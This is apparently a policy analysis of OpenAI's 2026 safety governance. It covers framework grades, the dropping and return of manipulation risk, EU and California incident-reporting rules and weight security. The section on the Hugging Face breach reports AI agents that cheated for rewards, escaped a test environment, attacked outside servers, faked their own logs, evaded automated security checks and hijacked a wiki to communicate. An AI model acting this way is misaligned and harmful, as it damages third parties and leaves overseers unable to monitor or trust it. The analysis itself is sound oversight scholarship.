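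The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score a company would get by matching the best of the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Group | OpenAI | Anthropic | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% | 26% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 38% | 41% | 21% | 54% |
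| Risk governance | 35% | 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 33% | 34% | 18% | 54% |

OpenAI came second overall and first in the two groups on identifying and analysing risks. It scored 90 per cent for how it draws out a model's full abilities, and the same for its Safety Advisory Group and board committee.

OpenAI scored only 16 per cent for setting a limit on acceptable risk. It had defined severe harm but not what probability of that harm would be unacceptable. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a limit that would be usable, a chance of less than 1 per cent per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. OpenAI scored zero for internal audit and 10 per cent for numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, a score no company beat. Its first Preparedness Framework had included a programme for discovering new categories of risk, but the 2025 version dropped it.

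OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level scored 50 per cent, the joint highest. Stelling and colleagues objected that OpenAI could resume work once it had specified the safeguards, without having to prove them sufficient. The objection is slightly harsh, because elsewhere in the document OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while it develops a Critical model.

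The grades measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a terse document could score badly. They also measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company could score well for having capability thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers describe their standard as aspirational. The scoring involves so much judgement that the one-point difference between OpenAI and Anthropic means little. The low marks on acceptable risk are more informative, since anyone can check that the documents give no number for it.

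Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn than to holding them accountable. Vague language is a bigger problem for accountability than for learning, because a company that is learning can revise its methods as it finds out what works. California and the EU now use these documents to hold companies accountable.

If the researchers graded the Governance Framework by itself, OpenAI would probably gain points for covering manipulation and for its loss-of-control tiers. It would probably lose points on safeguards, because the new document omits the Preparedness Framework's requirements for High models and its promise to halt development. OpenAI's score for defining acceptable risk might rise a little because the new document gives more exact figures for severe harm, but the company still doesn't state what probability of such harm it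 would accept.

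## Harmful manipulation: removed in 2025, back in 2026 without tiers

OpenAI's release procedure depends on which tier a model is in, but the Governance Framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation. For the first sixteen months of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI did have four levels for persuasion, and it tested models against them before release.

### The original persuasion levels

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI gave each model one of four ratings.

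| Level | What the model's content could do |
|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a generic article or website |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human writing |
| High | Change someone's beliefs, and possibly lead them to do things they otherwise wouldn't |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

Medium and High are hard to tell apart. A good newspaper column sometimes changes a reader's beliefs, so a model that matched human columnists could fit either description. The difference mattered because OpenAI had promised not to release any model above medium risk (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025).

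OpenAI used these levels to rate GPT-4o, released in 2024. According to the model's system card, OpenAI had people read AI-written articles or talk to a chatbot about political topics, then compared the change in their opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. The AI was no more persuasive overall, but it did better than the humans in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as just inside Medium for text and Low for voice. GPT-4o's overall rating was Medium only because of persuasion, since it was Low in the other three categories.

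OpenAI later added a test based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Human judges rated how persuasive replies from models and people were. Replies from OpenAI's models of late 2024 and early 2025 scored higher than roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the human replies. OpenAI still rated these models Medium because they were not clearly more persuasive than nearly all people, though they were close to that threshold.

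### The removal in April 2025

OpenAI dropped the category in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. It argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that the risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" in the policy.

OpenAI did not specify which of its five criteria persuasion failed. Severity is the most obvious candidate, because propaganda can contribute to mass killing but does so indirectly, through the actions of many other people. OpenAI could measure persuasiveness, but the measurability criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and a shift of a few points in an opinion survey is a poor guide to that. A risk must also be new, and governments ran influence campaigns long before 2021. This is a weaker reason for exclusion, because OpenAI counts a familiar harm as new if AI makes it possible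 at a much lower cost. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. People can correct false beliefs, though undoing an election is harder.

Leaving persuasion out was therefore a reasonable application of the criteria. But OpenAI introduced those criteria in the same revision, so they don't independently justify the decision.

OpenAI kept working on manipulation in other ways, none of which required a persuasion test before release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what would replace the category: the Model Spec, which is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave; restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. OpenAI also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are. It was supporting state legislation on content provenance and belonged to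 the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that develops ways to label where images and other media come from.

Goldman and Kahn collected reactions in *Fortune*. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and two other institutions, said the decision "ignores context", because persuasion may be dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people in authoritarian states. A threshold based on total deaths and damage does have this weakness, because it can miss serious harm to a vulnerable group. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs" (large language models). He also wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, but offered no evidence.

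Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said more broadly that it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their models were approaching it. OpenAI's results on the Reddit test lend her concern some support, but they don't show that OpenAI made the change because of them. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral, describing AI's persuasive abilities in politics as "still a contested issue".

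The main independent defence came from a safety researcher whose employer had not authorised him to speak publicly. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service, because the risk was hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous and ambivalent than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. He seems right that the risk is ambivalent. Goldman and Kahn note that researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories. The same ability could presumably spread such theories, so a high score on a persuasion test doesn't show whether a model will do good or harm.

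When OpenAI published the Governance Framework, Marchetti wrote that "critics note" OpenAI had "quietly dropped manipulation" the previous April, but did not name the critics. Radsch and Etzioni are the clearest named examples of people who had made the complaint, both more than a year earlier. "Quietly" is also unfair, because OpenAI listed the change in its announcement and explained it in the document.

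### The return in May 2026

The Governance Framework's entry on manipulation is three sentences long. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" because manipulation is a new area of systemic risk, and expects the approach to change substantially. OpenAI also repeats its view from earlier in the document that these risks may be best addressed by system-wide measures, such as monitoring after deployment, "rather than model evaluations before deployment".

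OpenAI calls manipulation "exploratory", but it also uses that word for most of its loss-of-control tiers, which it published, so the label doesn't explain why manipulation has no tiers. The manipulation entry refers to "this risk tier" but doesn't include one. OpenAI may have written a provisional tier for the unpublished European framework and removed it from the summary, or the phrase may be left over from an earlier draft.

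OpenAI's definition of the risk also favours its preferred solution. It describes "influence operations, election interference, or other coordinated campaigns", in which groups of people misuse a model and may leave traces in their accounts. OpenAI omitted the details in the Code of Practice's definition, which focuses on the model's ability to persuade, deceive and target individuals. The Code mentions multi-turn conversations in which people cannot tell they are being influenced. It covers attempts to influence high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations, and distorted beliefs as well as behaviour.

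Suppose a lobbying firm used a chatbot to manipulate twelve members of a parliamentary committee in long private conversations. The Code's definition plainly covers this. OpenAI's might, because it begins with "the strategic distortion of human behavior", but none of its examples resembles this case. Twelve conversations would also produce much less suspicious activity for monitoring to detect than a network of fake accounts would.

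### The Code's rule on tiers

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that manipulation is one of the Code's four specified risks, which providers must always assess. This requirement is stronger than some had expected. In April 2025 Goldman and Kahn reported that members of the European Parliament were worried about a draft that made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

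In a comment on the Code's final text, the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD, 2025) welcomed the reference to manipulation but called the framing "too vague", especially on elections and civic participation. It also complained that the Code mentions risks to democracy only under manipulation. This is slightly overstated, because the Code also lists democratic processes among its examples of other risks that companies must consider.

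Measure 4.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to set risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and they must include at least one that the model under assessment has not yet reached. Signatories may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the Code's four specified risks. Harmful manipulation is one of the four, so signatories must set tiers for it even if they have good reasons to think tiers don't suit it.

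This rule is meant to make companies commit early. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that a company must decide in advance which capability levels would be unacceptable, rather than use its discretion around the time of release. Monitoring can't achieve this because it begins when people are already using the model.

The table compares the Code's main requirements for manipulation with OpenAI's public text.

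| Requirement in the Code | OpenAI's public answer |
|---|---|
| Identify manipulation as a systemic risk | Included, with a shorter definition |
| Run state-of-the-art evaluations before placing a model on the market | Prefers monitoring after deployment |
| Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Makes estimates for the other three risks; "early stages" for this one |
| Define measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | None described |
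| Decide whether the risk is acceptable before proceeding | A general procedure that refers to tiers "for each systemic risk category" |
| Monitor the model after release | Included, and the preferred approach |

The rule on tiers is strict, but a company can satisfy it with fairly little. A risk estimate can be a single qualitative rating, such as "moderate", if the company uses adequate methods to reach it. The Code does not prescribe the wording or number of tiers. OpenAI could have adapted its levels from 2023 to 2025, which were imperfect but already described a model's capabilities.

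OpenAI could try to rely on a recital in the Code that allows for alternative methods if a provider can demonstrate that they are at least as safe and more efficient. But OpenAI would have to show that monitoring alone meets this standard, and in its public document it gives only its opinion that it does, without evidence. A general recital would also be a weak basis for ignoring a measure that addresses this exact case.

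The AI Office seems to regard monitoring as an addition to testing. On 17 July 2026 it met the Code's signatories and explained how to use data on models in real-world use. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, such data can "complement pre-deployment evaluations". CADE's account doesn't mention manipulation or OpenAI, so it is only indirect evidence of how the office would judge this case.

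If the full European framework has no tiers for manipulation, OpenAI is not following Measure 4.1. That would not by itself prove a breach of the AI Act, because the Code is voluntary. But OpenAI would have to justify a different approach for this risk and could not just rely on having signed the Code.

The public cannot tell whether the tiers exist. OpenAI may have left them out of its summary, and the reference to "this risk tier" is a small sign that it did. But OpenAI also writes that it is in the early stages of developing an approach to assessing this risk, which suggests that its assessment is incomplete. It seems most likely that OpenAI has either a rough tier or none. Whether the tiers exist doesn't matter under California's SB 53, which doesn't cover manipulation.

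### What monitoring found in 2026

OpenAI's argument about monitoring is worth considering apart from the Code, because a rule can require the wrong thing. The best evidence for the argument comes from OpenAI's own investigations.

On 25 August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The investigation started with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website of copied and misattributed academic work, and to an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

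OpenAI reported two larger cases on 8 October in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russian case involved the Social Research Center, a research organisation in Latin America that Russian operatives appeared to control through a fake persona called Mia Clark. Most of the activity aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and some targeted politics in Argentina and Bolivia. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the centre publicly described itself as a platform on the Indian diaspora. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what it published was their own research.

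According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it. Antoniuk notes that they did use it to fake leaked documents. This work doesn't require an unusually persuasive model, so a persuasion test would have been of little use, and a tier based on persuasiveness would not have affected it.

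Monitoring gave OpenAI a view of the operation that the public did not have. Huo (2026) explained in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the reports revealed influence campaigns no one had previously attributed to Russia.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reported that the operators in the Iranian case invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. They posted more after war broke out between the United States and Iran in 2026. They also used AI to write many social media comments, but these seem to have attracted little attention. The articles, which went through editors at about a dozen real outlets, were apparently more effective.

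These cases support a good part of OpenAI's argument. An influence operation depends on people, money, false identities and access to the press, and a test of the model alone can't measure those. But the cases also show the limits of monitoring. By the time OpenAI banned the Russian accounts, some of the group's false claims had spread far enough for officials to deny them. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a six-step scale of how far such campaigns spread, its highest rating for any operation it had disrupted. The group had also been careless in describing its work to an American company's chatbot. A more careful group could avoid OpenAI's monitoring by writing its reports by hand or running a model on its own computers.

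OpenAI can count only the operations it finds, so a list of successful bans doesn't show what share of operations it catches. The scale used in these cases also measures only how far a story travels, and a story can travel widely without changing many minds.

### Whether persuasion can be measured beforehand

Researchers can measure how much a model changes people's minds with randomised experiments. They ask people for their views, randomly assign some to talk with a model that argues for a position and others to a control conversation, and then ask again. The model's effect is the difference in how much the two groups' views changed.

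*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually large study of AI persuasion, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three experiments with almost 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference. When the researchers combined the most effective techniques, the model shifted opinions by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. A sizeable part of the effect remained a month later.

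The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made the claims less accurate. A company designing a safeguard could therefore test the accuracy of a model's claims as well as its persuasiveness. That gets closer to what regulators mean by manipulation than a persuasion score alone, which can't distinguish honest advocacy from dishonest advocacy.

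Elections are a harder test because many voters have already made up their minds. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, with about 2,300 people, a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points.

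These numbers probably overstate what would happen in a real campaign. The participants had agreed to talk with a chatbot, whereas most voters would ignore one or give up after a sentence. A rise in support also may not change a vote, since someone who goes from 20 to 24 out of 100 still votes against the candidate. But the experiments show that it is possible to measure a model's effect before its release and compare it with that of an earlier model or a human campaigner. The anonymous researcher claimed that the risk is hard to evaluate, which is true of the eventual harm but less true of the model's ability to persuade.

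A simple formula shows how testing and monitoring fit together:

votes changed = people reached × average change in the chance of voting for the candidate

Suppose, with invented figures, that a covert operation plans to use chatbots to talk to 100,000 voters. Each conversation raises the chance of a vote for its preferred candidate by half a percentage point with an older model and by two points with a newer one.

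| When monitoring stops the operation | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 500 votes | 2,000 votes |
| After 80,000 voters | 400 votes | 1,600 votes |
| After 10,000 voters | 50 votes | 200 votes |

Early detection prevents more harm here than reverting to the weaker model, which supports OpenAI's emphasis on monitoring. But the newer model changes as many votes in 25,000 conversations as the older one does in 100,000, so investigators have a quarter of the time to limit the damage to the same level. Without a test before release, OpenAI would not know that its monitoring needed to be faster.

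OpenAI already combines the two methods for cyberattacks. It may well be right that monitoring is the better mitigation for manipulation, but that doesn't mean it can skip assessing the capability.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind, whose parent company has also signed the Code, chose to set a threshold for harmful manipulation. It added the risk to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in version 3.0, published in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own policy. METR includes that version among the twelve companies' safety policies.

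DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". A model reaches the one for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions with people, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. DeepMind tests its models against this threshold and reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it.

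DeepMind's threshold is imprecise. It doesn't put a number on "substantially", and two careful testers could disagree about which contexts are high-stakes. Requiring severe harm also brings back part of the difficulty that led OpenAI to drop the category, because a laboratory experiment can measure a change in people's beliefs much more easily than the effects of that change on a country. A company could also set the bar so high that no model ever reached it.

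Even so, DeepMind's approach has an advantage over OpenAI's public one. DeepMind sets its threshold before the model exists, so it has to test for the capability and report whether the model has reached it, and outsiders can dispute the answer. The threshold also has roughly the form that Measure 4.1 requires, a capability level that the current model has not reached. OpenAI could adopt a similar threshold and still hold that monitoring is the better defence.

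## How safety incidents are found and reported

The Governance Framework outlines what OpenAI's staff do after a warning, but the working instructions are in an AI Safety Incident Response Plan that OpenAI has not published. A second unpublished plan covers cybersecurity incidents, some of which OpenAI may also have to report by law.

### From first warning to legal check

OpenAI describes roughly five steps:

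1. Someone or something detects a possible incident. The channels are automated monitoring, employees, complaints from users, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off OpenAI's platform.
2. Staff assess whether the event counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is, then notify the appropriate teams.
3. Response teams look for the root cause, scope and impact, and contain the incident if necessary.
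4. OpenAI makes longer-term repairs, and may write a retrospective on what it learned.
5. OpenAI analyses whether any law requires a report, or whether it should contact anyone outside the company voluntarily. If a report is due, staff gather the information and send it by the deadline.

OpenAI's internal definition of an incident is broader than the legal ones. This is sensible because an employee who notices something odd doesn't have to work out whether a statute covers it before reporting it.

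The outline doesn't include the severity levels, a time limit for any step, or who has the authority to stop a model. The order of the steps could also be a problem, because OpenAI plans to take the information for a report from "the investigation and remediation phase", and some legal deadlines would require a first report long before the repairs were finished. Presumably the legal check starts earlier in practice, since OpenAI promises to meet the deadlines.

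### What California wants to know

Only four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025):

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
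- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The first three categories require actual harm. According to a California Assembly bill analysis, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. So if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of OpenAI's most dangerous model, OpenAI would not have to report the theft under the first category unless somebody was hurt.

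A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES can be very short. It includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

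Developers and members of the public can file reports through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES may share them with the governor, the legislature or the federal government, and from 2027 it must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. The public may therefore never learn whether a particular company reported a particular event.

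### The European deadlines

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets reporting deadlines for these incidents and adds one for cybersecurity breaches.

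| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of model weights, whether by a thief or by the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

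The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Indirect involvement counts, and so does a reasonable suspicion of a causal link. The first report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. It covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response, but the root-cause analysis can come later. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The European Commission has published a form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

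The two regimes differ greatly in which incidents developers must report. If a criminal used a model to lock a hospital's computers for a day and no patient came to harm, the developer would have five days to report the attack under the Code but would not have to report it under SB 53.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026, less than eight weeks after publishing the Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models had left an internal test environment and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and they broke in to get the test answers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI first called the other, which did most of the damage, a "pre-release model", then clarified a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never intended to release.

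OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the dates. The "agents" in the table are copies of the models working on separate tasks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to a hacking evaluation; they advise that it doesn't need to stop |
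| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocks out an internal service, and responders find that someone has gained administrator-level control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert prompts an investigation, which connects OpenAI's models to the attack; OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
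| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used other people's accounts on four other services. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

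The scale was also unusual. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board that others had set up, and that 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the breach a "warning shot". The company attributed it to four habits: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on other agents' goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the breach. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got the correct answer by cheating but wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had got it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face, which did not raise their scores.

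### Where the procedure failed

Triage seems to have failed worst of the framework's five steps. OpenAI had warnings from employees and automated tools in May, June and early July, but didn't recognise how serious they were. The people who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know about the message board or didn't grasp its significance, although another team had seen agents using it in May. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

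OpenAI was not running its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning on these evaluations. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed the connection only when Hugging Face recognised the stolen credentials.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI policy advocates, argues that the details "strongly suggest that the hack was foreseeable and avoidable". It also points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the board's Safety and Security Committee heard about the earlier failures. The criticism is a little harsh on the staff who answered the June alert, since a test of hacking ability will naturally set off security alarms. It is much fairer about July, because by then OpenAI knew of a serious compromise of its own systems, and it resumed the evaluations two days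 later, after fixing the flaws it had found.

OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. The protocol will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can decide to pause or end an activity. Staff who receive a serious alert now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. These rules would fill the main gaps in the framework's public outline, but OpenAI has so far described them only in its technical report.

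### Whether California required a report

The breach clearly falls outside the three Californian categories that require harm, because nobody was injured and the known financial damage is far below $1 billion. The remaining category is deception of the developer. A few days after the disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

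Part of their doubt was whether the agents had deceived OpenAI at all. The agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the public didn't yet know whether they had tried to hide it. Evidence from August makes deception much more likely. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reported that they found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, they also found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans.

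The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not deception of its staff or an attack on a real company. Some of the earlier misbehaviour also took place in training, outside any evaluation.

Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet was that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases that risk somewhat, and this breach fell far short of causing mass casualties. But SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control as two routes to catastrophe, and these agents did both. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that several experts thought the models had reached OpenAI's own Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI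 later gave that rating to a different model, Astra.

The state took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. OpenAI and the outside investigators did not publish their findings until 26 August, and Cal OES does not appear to have revisited the question since. Given the August evidence, the case for a mandatory report looks at least as strong as the case against, though it still depends on how a court would read "materially increased".

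If the duty applied, the deadline was about 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI made the connection. Neither OpenAI nor the state has publicly mentioned a report on the breach. OpenAI could have filed one voluntarily, or described the breach in its regular confidential summary of risks from internal use. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

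A mandatory report might have added little in this case. The statute requires so few details that the state learned far more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure, which came a day after the company identified its models as the likely attackers. But OpenAI disclosed this after Hugging Face had already gone public. A company would be under much less pressure to disclose an attack that its victim hadn't noticed.

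Since then, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states have told the company to preserve its documents. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same words as California, so a similar breach would raise the same doubt under their laws.

### Whether the EU required one

The breach fits the Code's wording better. It was a serious cybersecurity breach, so the first report would have been due around 25 July. It is less certain that the breach also meets the AI Act's underlying definition, because a court would have to treat stolen data and compromised servers as serious harm to property.

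The research model that did most of the damage poses a bigger problem. The Next Web points out that the Act's reporting duty applies to models on the EU market, and this one was never on any market. The law on this point is unsettled, as it is for internal models generally. Under the Code, companies should track serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development, but the Code is voluntary and can't widen the Act's scope.

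Regulators have a simpler argument with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was commercially available. OpenAI found that agents running it executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data into a public dataset. The agents ran test versions with fewer safeguards than customers get, but the Code covers even a model's indirect involvement in a breach, and this model was directly involved. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market by then, OpenAI probably owed the AI Office a report about its part in the attack, whatever the status of the other model.

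It is not publicly known whether OpenAI sent one. By 31 July, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about recent hacking incidents, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not yet compel OpenAI to hand over information, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August.

The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed a report on a different event, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. Regnier added that such reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about planned measures. The filing suggests that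 OpenAI doesn't regard its agents' unauthorised activity as a purely internal matter, though it may have reported the event only as a precaution.

OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing misbehaviour during training, evaluation or deployment, and that the company is working with dozens of regulators on the issue, PYMNTS reported. The claim about standards fairly describes California's rules but is less convincing for Europe, where the Code OpenAI signed sets a timetable for reporting and lists what to include.

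### OpenAI's request to extend SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web reported that OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting round a company's internal controls.

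The proposed definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. But monitoring alone would not have prevented it, because OpenAI's tools raised an alert on 27 June and the evaluation continued. Arnold and Llerena propose a broader requirement, under which companies would report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security, even if nobody has been harmed. An agency could refine the list over time, and most reports could have relaxed deadlines. Under this requirement, the state could have learned of the events of early July before the agents reached Hugging Face, if the deadline for reporting them was short enough.

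Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, raised the main objection to OpenAI's request. He argued that smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring, which could create a regulatory "moat" around companies like OpenAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made a similar point in its 2025 letter to Newsom, when it was arguing for fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Kimura accepted that the protections might still be necessary.

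The objection matters little while SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, because few small companies can afford to train one. It would matter more if California lowered that threshold. A start-up that did train such a model could also be affected, because the law's incident rules apply to every frontier developer regardless of revenue. The legislature could avoid this by limiting the monitoring duty to companies above the $500 million revenue threshold.

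Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI and a frequent critic of OpenAI, welcomed the specific request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, and that hearing it from OpenAI helps. He found the company's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny".

OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and no such amendment appears to have passed. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's yearly review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so any change to that definition would have to start with the legislature.

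## Security, model reports and outside experts

Regulators use incident reports to learn what has already gone wrong. To judge OpenAI's precautions before an incident, people outside the company depend on security audits, OpenAI's reports on each model, and the evaluators it gives access to.

### What a thief would gain

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model without most of OpenAI's safeguards. If a thief runs a copy on their own hardware, OpenAI can't cut off their access, monitor their use or recall the copy. The model's training to refuse some requests is stored in the weights, but further training can often remove it. Someone who stole Astra's weights could probably get close to the version that OpenAI reserves for vetted defenders.

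Besides encrypting the weights and controlling who can reach them, OpenAI restricts the interfaces through which staff and programs use them. Only authorised people get access, which OpenAI monitors and rate-limits. A rate limit can make copying the weights much slower. If a model's weights filled two terabytes (an invented figure), copying them would take 23 days at a megabyte per second, but 33 minutes at a gigabyte per second. OpenAI doesn't publish its limits.

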